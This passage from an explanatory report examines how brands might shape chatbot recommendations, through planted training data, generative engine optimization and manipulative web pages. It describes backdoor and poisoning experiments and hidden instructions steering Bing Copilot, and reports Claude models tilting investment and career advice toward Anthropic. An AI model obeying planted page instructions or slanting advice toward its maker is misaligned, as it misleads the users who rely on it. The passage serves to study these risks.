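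The amount of text needed to make a model favour a brand depends on whether the number of tokens matters or their share of the training data. In the experiment with printers, it took an estimated million tokens per comparison. If the number matters, a million might also be enough for Olmo 3, and one person with a chatbot could produce that in an afternoon. If the share matters, the same preference would take 59 million of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, the length of more than 400 novels. A developer could still supply that easily by repeating pages, but an outsider would have to get it all past the developer's filters.

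### From the laboratory to a commercial chatbot

Most of these experiments used models small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues trained their largest from-scratch model on 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the number used for Olmo 3. The fine-tuning evidence includes a former commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which they also planted triggered behaviour through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Cho and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and still found a large effect for one stereotype, but smaller shifts for the others.

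Later training is a more serious obstacle to a preference planted in pretraining. After Graf and colleagues gave their models a round of clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the planted effect remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in models of 709 million parameters and above. If planted text had raised Fennick's mention rate by 20 points and less than 15% of that increase survived, Fennick would keep less than 3 points.

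The preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted were still measurable in models of up to 7 billion parameters after two stages of clean fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may weaken the effect without removing it. Their planted text imitated conversations with an assistant, which may have helped the preferences carry over to a chatbot. In the same experiments, fine-tuning did undo an attempt to make the model obey harmful requests after a trigger. The language-switching behaviour that Souly and colleagues planted also faded with further training on clean text, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. Neither study reproduced the long fine-tuning that a commercial chatbot goes through.

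Filtering seems to be a weaker barrier. Graf and colleagues put planted question-and-answer comments into copies of real web pages and ran them through the filters that the Allen Institute uses for Olmo 3's training text. Among pages whose comments the text extractor had kept, 5.5% of those with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of those with ordinary comments. The difference was not significant, so the filters were discarding pages for reasons other than the planted comments. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and in a separate test of that step, about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

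Nearly all of this research assumes an attacker who inserts text into the training data and then has no further control. A developer that had taken Fennick's money would have much more control. It could add the examples after filtering, or in the last stage of fine-tuning so that no later training weakened their effect. It could also compare the finished model with the previous version and adjust. Filtering and later training therefore protect a developer from outsiders, but we can infer little from them about what a willing developer could do.

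Even a willing developer might find it hard to produce the right amount of preference. The models that Baumgärtner and colleagues altered sometimes brought up the chosen subject in answer to unrelated questions. A chatbot that praised Coca-Cola in 95% of its answers would be in the news within hours, whereas Fennick is paying for 19% instead of 12%, in answers that otherwise look normal.

The pretraining experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Graf and colleagues check whether a model gives a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted brand than to one favouring its rival. A model that moves from just below even odds to just above counts as converted, while one that already leaned slightly towards the brand and now strongly prefers it counts as unchanged. The rate at which a model mentions the brand can't be calculated from this score.

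In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models that continued their pretraining on false facts changed their answers abruptly at particular points in training, rather than gradually as the planted text accumulated. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which suggests that a model's beliefs about well-documented subjects may not be harder to change. If brand preferences shift in the same way, a developer aiming for a 7-point gain might see no effect for a while and then far overshoot, though it could save several versions of the model during training and choose between them.

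A trained preference can be subtler and involve no brand name. Chaudhari and colleagues also altered examples so that a model summarising reviews of a recipe would suggest a meat dish to go with it, even if the recipe was vegetarian. The teacher did this in 46.8% of its summaries and the student in 72.4%. This resembles the framing Qiu and Mei describe, which benefits a whole category of product. They point out that existing detectors are good at finding advertising text inserted into an answer, but that the evidence for this does not cover framing.

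Rates of 47% and 72% are still easy to notice, but a shift of a few points would be harder to spot, partly because ordinary training already moves brand choices by more than that. Parikh measured shifts of 11 to 24 points from ordinary chatbot training, though these were in choices between named brands and so are not directly comparable with a mention rate. A developer that saw Fennick gain 7 points between two versions would have no particular reason to suspect a payment.

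## Can a firm buy its way in by filling the web with text?

A company that has no deal with an AI developer can still try to influence chatbots by filling the web with praise for itself. This can work within hours if the chatbot searches the web before answering, especially when little else has been written on the subject. Nobody has yet shown that such text has changed the weights of a commercial model.

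### Two routes from a web page to an answer

According to *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026), firms doing generative engine optimization add statistics, quotations and sources to their own pages, seek reviews and coverage on other sites, and make sure that AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) can read the result.

Most of this work is aimed at retrieval, in which the chatbot turns the user's question into search queries, a search system returns pages, and the model writes its answer from some of them. A new page can influence answers within hours, and its influence ends when somebody deletes it or other pages outrank it. Most retrieved pages go uncited. In 27 ChatGPT conversations that the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined in July 2026, the chatbot cited only 3.1% of the 3,554 pages it retrieved, according to Rijo.

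The route through pretraining takes much longer. A crawler has to collect the page, the page has to pass the developer's filters, and the developer has to train a later model on the filtered text. Deleting the page after that does not change the trained model.

The weights may also affect what the chatbot retrieves. In 21 of Mohanadasan's 27 conversations, ChatGPT's first search named a brand that the user had not typed. ChatGPT had not fetched any pages yet, so the name probably came from the weights. Brands named in these searches reached the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the retrieved pages. The sample is small, and the named brands may have been famous enough to do well anyway. If the pattern holds, though, Fennick could publish excellent pages and still lose to Nike because ChatGPT searched for Nike by name.

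### From a 40% gain to almost none

The term comes from Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, who built a benchmark of 10,000 questions and used 1,000 of them for testing. For each question, they gave the top five Google results to GPT-3.5 Turbo and had it write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages, using nine different methods in turn, and measured how much more of the answer relied on it. The score for a page *c* was

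$$\text{visibility}(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \text{ citing } c} |s| \, e^{-\text{pos}(s)/n}}{\sum_{s} |s|}$$

where |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(*s*) is its place in the answer and *n* is the number of sentences. A long passage near the top therefore counts for more than a short one near the end. The researchers then scaled the scores so that the pages behind each answer added up to 100%.

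An unedited page scored 19.3% on average, close to the 20% it would get if all five pages shared the answer equally. Adding quotations raised its score to 27.2%, a gain of about 8 percentage points. The often-repeated claim that GEO can increase visibility by about 40% comes from this result and refers to the relative increase. Stuffing the page with search keywords, an old trick for ranking higher on Google, lowered its score to 17.7%.

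The experiment started with pages that Google had already ranked in its top five, so it could not show whether rewriting helps a page get retrieved. It also measured how much the model wrote about a source, not whether the model recommended it. A chatbot can write three sentences about Fennick's cushioning and then recommend a different product.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how early the model cited a page, which is closer to a recommendation. It tested similar rewrites on retail products, video games, books and three kinds of factual or debate question. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement. The best rewrite moved a retail product up by about a third of a place on average, whereas putting its page first in the list the model received moved it up by 2.8 places. With Anthropic's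 Claude 3.5 Haiku, no rewrite helped significantly, and all of them moved retail products down on average.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results to the choice of measure. This is probably only part of the explanation, since Aggarwal and colleagues found almost as large a gain when they gave extra weight to sentences near the top. The two teams also used different models. Whatever the explanation, the later results suggest that a firm with a limited budget should spend it on being found. They also suggest that any advantage from rewriting is temporary. The average gain shrank steadily as more competing sellers adopted the same method, because one product can move up the list only if another moves down.

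The most recent test used real web pages and current chatbots. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, invented 80 brands and published six pages for each, with identical specifications and almost identical prices. One page had plain text, and a different GEO method had rewritten each of the other five. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok then ranked the six pages. Pages rewritten by CORE, the most successful method, came first for 66% to 76% of the brands, compared with 17% expected by chance.

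That is a large effect, but several details limit what a seller could expect from it. The researchers had improved some of CORE's pages using ChatGPT's own rankings. Any two of the chatbots chose the same winner for only 49% to 66% of brands. The order of the links mattered a great deal. On Gemini, with all prices equal, CORE won 82.5% of the time when the links were shuffled separately for each brand, but less than 30% under either of two fixed orders. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of visiting the pages, usually put CORE's version last and most often chose the plain one. The researchers also gave the chatbots the addresses, so the experiment didn't test whether a search would have found the pages.

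### Pages that manipulate the model

Instead of making a page more useful or persuasive, a firm can try to manipulate the model that reads it. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, mostly with instructions hidden from human visitors. They set up pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these and real cameras from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended the invented cameras in 34.0% of trials when their pages were honest and in 59.4% when the pages were manipulative, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

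Their best-known figure is that manipulation made a camera 2.5 times more likely to be recommended than an equally good invented rival. Copilot always recommended both cameras before the manipulation, so the promoted camera's rate could not rise, and the whole difference came from Copilot recommending the rival less often. A company that tracked only its own mention rate would not notice an attack like this on another company.

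To avoid contaminating real search results, the researchers mostly told the chatbot to look at their own website, so their pages did not have to compete for a search ranking. They reported the problem to the companies before publishing, and Microsoft said it was building further protections. The exact rates therefore apply to a product from 2024. The basic weakness is harder to fix, because an assistant that compares products has to read what sellers write about them.

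### The fitness tracker that never existed

On 15 March 2026, World Consumer Rights Day, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV devoted part of its annual exposé of business misconduct to GEO. Its example was the Apollo-9, an invented fitness wristband with "quantum-entanglement sensors" and "black hole-level battery life". City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) gives the fullest English account.

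An industry insider bought a program called Liqing GEO on an e-commerce site and entered made-up features for the Apollo-9 wristband. The program wrote more than a dozen promotional articles with invented customer feedback and posted two of them. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9, and its answer quoted the articles. Over the next three days, he posted 11 more, including fake expert reviews and industry rankings. He then asked several models to recommend a smart health bracelet, without naming the Apollo-9, and two listed it prominently.

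The second result is more worrying. The Apollo-9 exists only in those articles, so a model that searches for it by name has nothing else to read. But the wristband had to compete with real products to be recommended in answer to a general question, and that took three more days and 11 more articles. Some press accounts conflate the two results and report that the recommendations came within hours.

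This was a television demonstration, not an experiment. CCTV did not name the two models, and the published accounts omit how many other models failed to recommend the wristband and how often anyone repeated the question. CCTV also had its own reasons for running the story. According to China Media Project (2026), which studies Chinese media, the story was part of a coordinated official campaign in which "AI poisoning" also refers to ideological threats to the Communist Party.

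Some firms already sell this service. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a product into the top three on any AI platform. CGTN (2026), CCTV's English-language channel, adds that some providers sell false stories about a client's competitors. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) describes a boiler maker in Qingdao that bought a six-month package from a GEO firm. The firm used AI to write articles and posted them through thousands of accounts. During that period, AI assistants listed the boiler maker first when users asked for boiler brands.

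Prices are low. Three-month subscriptions sold on Chinese shopping sites cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project. Influencing what investors hear about a company's earnings costs more, roughly 50,000 yuan a quarter, according to Caixin Global's (2026) AI-generated summary of its own article. The vendors reportedly guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the results will see the company's preferred version.

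Nobody seems to know how big the market is. The most quoted figure comes from the Chinese firm iiMedia Research, which put it at 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in China in 2025 and $11.3 billion worldwide, as Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. But Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, repeats a South China Morning Post estimate of 250 million yuan for the same year, about 140 times less. At the top subscription price, the larger figure would require about 266,000 clients paying for a full year, and the smaller one about 1,900. The two estimates presumably count different things, perhaps because one includes ordinary marketing work that agencies now sell under the new name.

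### A hot-dog champion in 24 hours

The BBC reporter Thomas Germain did something similar without paying anybody. Schneier (2026) reports in *Poisoning AI Training Data* that Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

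Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for the subject Germain chose, so a single page can dominate the results. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, expects chatbots to be easier to sway on subjects they know little about, as human experts are, according to PPC Land's (2026) summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. That makes GEO more useful to a maker of industrial fittings than to a maker of running shoes.

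### Why "data poisoning" is usually the wrong name

Both cases became known as data poisoning, a term that properly applies only to training data. The title of Schneier's post refers to training data, and so does the OECD's entry on the Chinese case, *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China*. That entry is from a database of AI incidents with AI-generated descriptions. Cheng's (2026) headline, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, uses the term, but the article describes firms manipulating the information that AI retrieves.

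The timing shows that retrieval was responsible. No developer collects new web pages, trains a model on them and releases it in two hours. The answers also changed when the web changed. When Germain edited his article to insist that it was not satire, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while. Schneier posted about the stunt at 7:01 one morning, and by 10:42 a reader had pasted in an answer from Grok that called the article deliberately fake and mentioned Schneier's blog. The Star reported that a day after the Apollo-9 broadcast, some users were still getting the recommendation, but most chatbots had begun to explain that the product wasn't real. The developers may have stepped in, but they can hardly have retrained their models overnight.

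The sellers' promises fit this explanation. Lv reports that one provider said in a survey that clients would appear in several models' recommendations within seven working days of signing. Nobody could promise that for pretraining, because outsiders don't know when a developer will next collect pages or which ones it will keep.

Confusing retrieval with pretraining makes the danger and the remedy harder to judge. Caixin Global's summary explains that chatbots repeat what they find on the web, then cites the finding about 250 planted documents as confirmation. That finding concerns pretraining and has no bearing on how many articles it takes to sway a web search. If a false claim came through retrieval, the AI company can block the pages or rank them lower and the answers should recover, but blocking pages won't remove a claim that is already in the model's weights.

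Separating the routes also makes the companies' denials easier to assess. Cheng reports that Alibaba responded to the broadcast by saying such techniques had not affected the core reasoning capability of its Qwen model. That could be true even if Qwen had recommended the Apollo-9, because a model can repeat a false article without any change to its weights.

### Has seeded text changed any model's weights?

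No published evidence shows that commercial seeding has changed the weights of a deployed model, but it may have. Promotional articles stay on the web for years, developers collect enormous numbers of pages, and the filters that Graf and colleagues tested did not single out planted text.

Token counts give a rough idea of which campaigns could matter. If the Apollo-9's 13 articles averaged 750 words, they came to about 13,000 tokens. In the pretraining experiments by Zhang and colleagues, shifting a single comparison between two products took an estimated million tokens, nearly 80 times as much. The boiler maker's campaign was much larger. A thousand accounts posting one such article each would produce a million tokens. If only one article in 18 survived filtering, as in the test by Graf and colleagues, it would take 18,000 articles to get a million tokens into the training data, a number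 that a GEO firm with thousands of accounts could post.

If the effect depends on the planted tokens' share of the training data rather than their number, the campaign would need more than a million articles to have the same effect on a model like Olmo 3. Far fewer may be enough if the aim is only for the model to recognise an invented product's name.

To find out, a tester would have to turn web search off and ask the same question of a model trained before the campaign and one trained after it. Fennick's mention rate could rise for other reasons, so the tester should also track similar shoe brands that ran no campaign. This would account for changes that affected all the brands, such as new fine-tuning, but not for news about Fennick alone.

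A cleaner test would be to invent 40 brands, choose 20 at random, publish articles about those and keep the other 20 private. If a later model, with search off, recommended the published brands more often than the private ones, the articles would be the only plausible cause. Kong and colleagues have already done part of this unintentionally, since their 80 invented brands are on a public website. Once new models have been trained on pages collected after those brands went online, anyone could ask the models about them with search off, although the pages may be too few to have a detectable effect.

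The famous cases, the Apollo-9 and Germain's hot dogs, are no longer much use for such a test. They have been in the news worldwide, so most of the text about them in future training data will describe them as hoaxes.

### Where publicity ends and deception begins

Marketers object to being grouped with the people behind the Apollo-9. According to PPC Land, Aleyda Solis, who runs a search and AI optimization agency, complained that the Wall Street Journal had not distinguished brands that deserve to appear in an answer from those that don't. *Mandatory lessons* (Li, 2026) argues that businesses now have to learn GEO. If customers ask a chatbot which shoe suits flat feet, Fennick has good reason to publish a clear, accurate page about its shoes for flat feet, and the customers benefit too.

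GEO may also help small firms. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages behind an answer at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth more than doubled its visibility, while the top page lost 30% of its own. However, they tested this in a laboratory set-up with one old model, and big companies can buy the same services.

Critics reply that a paid recommendation is still an advertisement, even if it is accurate. Xie Yongjiang, a law professor quoted by The Star, calls GEO "stealth advertising" because it presents commercial information as neutral advice. His objection is strongest where the text hides its source. A page on Fennick's own website is obviously by Fennick, and users can see that when a chatbot cites it. Thirteen articles published under the names of invented reviewers hide who wrote them and the fact that they share one author.

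Hiding the author works because chatbots treat agreement between sources as a sign of truth. City News Service reports that the general manager of one GEO company told CCTV's reporters the key was to build "a sufficient evidence chain", so that all the sources a model checked would agree. First Page Sage, an American agency, places a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of them owned by its other clients. According to PPC Land, a few company blogs describing a hot tub as "highest-rated for sciatica" can be enough to make it ChatGPT's first choice. This practice can be deceptive even if the product is good and every sentence is defensible, because a chatbot treats statements paid for by one customer as separate endorsements.

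Invented facts are a clearer case, and techniques that sound respectable can introduce them. Adding statistics was one of the best methods in the original GEO research. When Kong and colleagues had a model apply it to their 80 products, all 80 descriptions contained figures that the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". The instructions had allowed hypothetical data. A seller who ordered this rewrite from an agency might never learn that the numbers were made up.

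A search engine would find it hard to enforce a line between these cases. Nestaas and colleagues note that a page is more likely to win if its wording closely matches the user's question, which ordinary search optimization has always encouraged. To tell a helpful match from a manipulative one, somebody would have to check whether the page's claim is true.

Honest firms are also under pressure to join in. In experiments with four competing products, Nestaas and colleagues found that each seller did better by manipulating its page, whatever the others did, but that all were recommended less often when every seller did it. Claude 3 Opus often gave no recommendation when several pages were manipulated. The founder of one Chinese GEO company told CCTV that his clients "all hope others won't engage in AI poisoning", even as they do it themselves, according to China Media Project.

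## Which brands do models already favour, and why?

Models tend to recommend brands that many people search for online, and they rank the same product higher under a real brand name than under an invented one. Both preferences can arise without payment, so an investigator looking for a paid preference would have to separate it from unpaid ones, some of which are very large.

### How to measure a preference

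A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single answer is weak evidence of which brands it favours. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* proposes asking the question many times, in separate conversations, and treating the answers as a sample.

Two measures then summarise the sample. Brand Recommendation Probability, or BRP@*k*, is the share of answers in which a brand is among the first *k* recommended. It is a mention rate that ignores anything below place *k*. Mean Reciprocal Rank (MRR) also takes account of position. A brand scores 1 for coming first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and its MRR is the average score over all *n* answers:

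$$\text{MRR}_b = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{r_{bj}}$$

Here $r_{bj}$ is the place of brand *b* in answer *j*, and the fraction counts as 0 if the brand is missing.

Suppose we ask a chatbot for five running shoe brands, five times over, and compare Fennick with a rival:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | BRP@5 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fennick | 1st | missing | 3rd | missing | 2nd | 3/5 = 0.60 | (1 + 1/3 + 1/2)/5 = 0.37 |
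| Rival | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd | 5/5 = 1.00 | (5 × 1/3)/5 = 0.33 |

The rival appears in every answer and Fennick is missing from two, but Fennick has the higher MRR, so each company could truthfully advertise itself as the chatbot's favourite.

The choice of brands to count also affects the result. A list taken from the model's answers would omit any brand the model leaves out, so the paper draws its list mainly from outside market data.

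Both measures show what a model recommends, but not why. A brand may come first because its products are good. A name swap tests the effect of the name itself. The researcher gives the model the same product description under different brand names and compares the results. Because the stated facts are the same, any consistent difference must come from the name.

### Do models favour popular brands?

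*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking* asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to recommend a cordless drill, a hiking jacket, a coffee maker, cat food and a boat cruise. Each model received each request 40 times, with web search off. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list of drills, while Craftsman and Black+Decker appeared in none. L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer did not appear in any list of jackets.

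A brand's fame explained little of the models' preferences. The researchers measured fame with a commercial salience score, which is roughly how readily a brand comes to mind. Disney Cruise Line scored 111 but had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of only 0.015, while Viking scored 70 and did well. For drills and jackets, the models tended to favour expensive brands.

Two months later, in November 2026, *The Popular Get More Popular* came to a different conclusion from a much larger audit. It put 80 shopping questions, drawn from real Italian web searches about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. Each question had four versions, one with no information about the buyer and three with different short descriptions of the buyer. The researchers put each version to each model ten times with search on and ten times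 with search off, and tracked 1,176 brands across the 19,200 answers.

Popularity here means how often people in Italy search Google for the brand's name. A model cites a brand when it lists the brand's own website as a source. With web search on, brands in the most popular fifth received between 1.4 and 2.8 times the average brand's share of mentions and citations, depending on the model. The link between popularity and mentions was significant in 23 of 24 combinations of model, sector and search setting, and the link between popularity and citations was significant in 8 of 12.

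The ratios are a better guide to how much popularity helps than the absolute difference. A brand that people search for ten times as often as another is mentioned in only 0.87 more answers out of every 100, but the researchers averaged over every question in a sector, so a maker of tennis rackets also counted as missing from answers about treadmills.

The two papers differ mostly in what they call popularity. In the September study, too, Google searches were the best predictor of a brand's prominence, with a correlation of 0.63, so both papers found that models favour heavily searched brands. The salience score measures something other than searches, and a brand like Disney can be famous without many people looking up its cruises.

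The samples also differ. The Italian audit included a brand only if at least one model had mentioned it five times or more in its sector. This rule excludes popular brands that the models ignore, like L.L.Bean in the September study, which makes the link with popularity look stronger than it is. It also excludes obscure brands that the models ignore, which makes the link look weaker.

It is also unclear whether popularity on Google leads chatbots to recommend a brand, or the reverse. PPC Land's *Brands named in ChatGPT's own query win mentions 33x more often* cites research by the analytics firm Similarweb, which found that brands recommended by AI were 2.5 times more likely to get a website visit within a week. More than half of those visits came through a search for the brand's name. Some brands may therefore be popular on Google partly because chatbots recommend them.

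On average, web search did not help smaller brands, even though it lets the model read about companies it would not otherwise have named. A tenfold increase in popularity went with 0.87 more mentions per 100 answers with search off and 0.89 more with search on. The effect varied by industry, with search roughly doubling the advantage of popular insurers on GPT-5.5 and slightly reducing that of popular travel brands. Gemini searched in only 44% of the answers where it could have. Those answers showed less favouritism, but they may have been responses to different kinds of question.

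Adding a few sentences about the buyer's circumstances, experience and budget to the question made more difference. It reduced the advantage of popular brands by 9% to 18%, although the smallest reduction was not statistically significant.

A similar test in the September study used two of the brands that had never appeared. When the researchers described a hobbyist who builds things at weekends, or a teacher who takes children on field trips, Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists of drills and L.L.Bean in 5% of the lists of jackets. When the request used phrases from the brands' marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. The models had evidently learned about both brands but didn't name them when asked simply for a drill or a jacket. Further tests are therefore needed before attributing a brand's absence from an answer to a gap in the training data.

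### The same product under another name

*Incumbent Advantage* tested a real skincare brand against nine invented ones with identical specifications. The real brand won all 670 valid trials, compared with about 67 expected by chance.

The same paper shows that this advantage disappears easily. When the researchers gave an invented brand clearly better specifications, the models chose the real brand in only 1.7% to 4.6% of trials, depending on the type of product. The researchers then varied the size of the difference and estimated that an invented brand would be chosen half the time if it had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. The pattern was similar for USB cables and batteries, which are easier to compare objectively than moisturisers.

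These averages combine models that behaved very differently. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o mini chose it in 92% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash in 83%, but Claude Sonnet in only 22%. Made-up clinical evidence could also influence the choice, about as much as an extra 0.17 stars, so a model that readily switches from a familiar brand isn't necessarily evaluating the products well.

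The researchers calculate that across all their trials, product details such as price and rating explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, and brand only 1.2%. Brand's share would have been larger if they had varied the prices and ratings less, and when the products were identical, the ranking depended entirely on the name. People who ask a chatbot which running shoe to buy rarely supply a table of ratings and prices, so the name can influence the answer more than the 1.2% suggests.

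*The Popular Get More Popular* tested names on real product pages, which differ in many ways. Four models, the three from its audit plus DeepSeek-V3.2, each ranked five pages. The brand and product names on one page varied, but the rest of its text stayed the same. Its average rank was 3.21 under its true names and 3.65 under invented ones. The page therefore ranked 0.44 places higher under its true names, equivalent to moving up one place in 44 of every 100 rankings.

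About 0.30 of those places came from the brand name and the other 0.14 from the product name. With the same invented product name, a little-known real brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented brand, but a better-known brand did not do significantly better than a little-known one. A simple preference for fame does not easily explain this. Popular brands may do well in open questions because models recall them more readily, and lose that advantage once all the candidates are listed.

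Rewriting the page without changing its facts, as GEO agencies recommend, moved it up by an average of 0.02 places. The data rule out a gain of more than 0.05 places, so a new company would benefit far more from a recognised name than from better copy.

A brand name can also lower a product's ranking. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, gave models five product profiles to choose from, sometimes with the brand names hidden. When they revealed the names to the small GPT model behind their ChatGPT tests, the American internet provider Spectrum appeared in the top three 33 percentage points less often, while Google Fiber gained 12 points. Many of the questions were about fibre internet and Spectrum is a cable company, so the name may have given the model a good reason to rank it lower.

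A preference for established brands is not necessarily a bias. Two shoes with identical specifications may not be equally good buys, because an established company has a record of honouring its guarantees, which an unknown one lacks. A sensible shopper might therefore use the brand name to break a tie, and so might a model.

In one version of their experiment, Chen and Koudas told the model that they had assigned the names at random and that the names carried no information. The same profile still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. A shopper who believed this statement would have ignored the names, so sensible inference doesn't explain the whole effect.

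*A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* found smaller effects in a different task. Microsoft researchers had GPT-4o judge whether 2,000 real retail advertisements suited the searches that triggered them, and replaced the retailer's name with each of six others. GPT-4o rated the advertisements "bad" 0.5 to 2 percentage points less often when they carried one large retailer's name than when they carried any of the other five. (Microsoft shifted the published percentages by undisclosed amounts for confidentiality, so only the differences are meaningful.) The order did not strictly follow popularity, since another retailer did slightly better when the researchers also counted "fair" ratings.

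They also tried removing company names from the advertisements. For searches that weren't about a particular company, a model that Microsoft had fine-tuned for this task predicted human ratings just as well without the names. Removing them made its predictions worse only when people had searched for a specific company, as one would expect.

A brand's home country can matter too, as can the model's. Betello and colleagues (2026), whose audit *The Popular Get More Popular* summarises, found that models from the United States, Europe and China favoured brands from their own region when ranking products. Stating where the shopper lived could change the rankings. An earlier study, cited in *Incumbent Advantage*, found that models centred on the United States preferred global brands of shoes and clothing to local ones. A Chinese model may recommend Chinese shoes simply because its training data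 contained more about them, although the same result would also serve a government that wanted to promote its exporters.

### Brand names in the search query

A preference in the weights affects an answer most directly when the chatbot doesn't search the web, which is common even for shopping questions. Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* estimates that in early August 2026, ChatGPT searched for 58% of questions comparing brands or other entities and answered the other 42% from its weights alone. Graphite is a marketing firm, and its estimate covers only comparison questions.

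When ChatGPT searches, it often puts brand names into the query before it has read any pages (see the previous section). In *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, Mohanadasan asked for the best AI note-taking app, and ChatGPT's first query listed seven products, including Granola, Otter and Fireflies. It then ran nine more searches, each aimed at one company's website.

He suspected the word "best" was responsible, so he tried questions without it. ChatGPT still added a brand in 10 of 11 recommendation requests that named no product. It looked up Granola's prices in response to the complaint "our meeting notes are a mess".

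The names varied when Mohanadasan repeated a question. ChatGPT searched for five of the same six language-learning apps the second time, but none of the same web-hosting companies. The results all come from one account in Dubai, and some searches included local companies although he had never mentioned where he lived. ChatGPT may have taken some names from stored information about him rather than from its weights. Mohanadasan also sells optimisation services. According to PPC Land, he later changed his article's title after finding that brands missing from the queries could still appear in the answer and even be the one recommended.

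Chen and Koudas provide better evidence, from 651 questions about home internet in the United States. With search off, they asked the model behind their ChatGPT tests which brands it would recommend, then turned search on and recorded its queries. The model included a brand in its searches 67% of the time if it had named that brand from memory for the same question, and 11% of the time if it had not.

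The preference continued into the later steps. The model was more likely to cite a website it had named from memory than an equally ranked one it hadn't. Such sites received 47% of its citations, compared with 25% for sites it had named for a different question. In 46% of cases where the model mentioned a brand that the user hadn't, none of the pages it cited named that brand.

*The Popular Get More Popular* seems to contradict this last figure. When GPT-5.5 searched, 95.5% of the brands it mentioned appeared in at least one of the sources returned to it. Both figures could be right, though, because the two studies tested different models and counted different things, and a page can be among the search results without being cited. A brand's appearance in a source also doesn't show that the model got the name there, because the model may have searched for that brand in the first place.

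That possibility is greatest for popular brands. Of the travel brands GPT-5.5 later mentioned, its first search included 45% of those in the most popular fifth, but only 7% of those in the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%, so how often the first search names brands depends heavily on the subject.

Which brands a model names also depends on how much it has learned about the market. Chen and Koudas repeated their work with questions about specialist software for architects and engineers, where the model could name few vendors from memory. It added a brand name to only 3% of its searches, compared with 28% for home internet. If an independent page that it cited named a vendor, the odds that the answer would name that vendor were about 40 times higher, compared with about four times higher for internet providers. Small companies in obscure markets therefore depend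 mostly on what the search finds.

Southern (2026) reports in *Some Brands On ChatGPT's Cited Pages Still Got Few Mentions* that brands ChatGPT rarely named without search were also mentioned less often when it searched, even when the pages it cited covered them.

None of these studies tested how changing a model's weights affects its searches, and Chen and Koudas describe the full chain from memory to citation as a hypothesis. But if it holds, a paid preference for Fennick could persist, or even grow stronger, when the model searches the web. The model would search for Fennick by name, find Fennick's website and some reviews, and cite them. The user would see a recommendation backed by genuine sources, with no sign that a payment had led the model to search for them.

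### Do models favour the companies that made them?

A developer can have a commercial interest in its model's answers even without a sponsor. Parikh's results, described earlier, suggest that Anthropic's models favour Claude, while Google's models recommend Chrome and Google search less often than other companies' models do.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between companies in questions that weren't about products. In one test, the user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's models showed no such preference, and Gemini gave a slightly higher probability when the company was Google.

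The investment question leaves some room for doubt, because a model might read it as being about that particular company's prospects. The researchers therefore also tested a request for career advice. The user had an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked only for a list of relevant research papers with short summaries. Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there.

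For example, one paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more interesting one, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 included it in 50% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The model also summarised the paper more favourably in the first case. Someone reading a single answer would have seen a list of real papers and had no reason to suspect anything.

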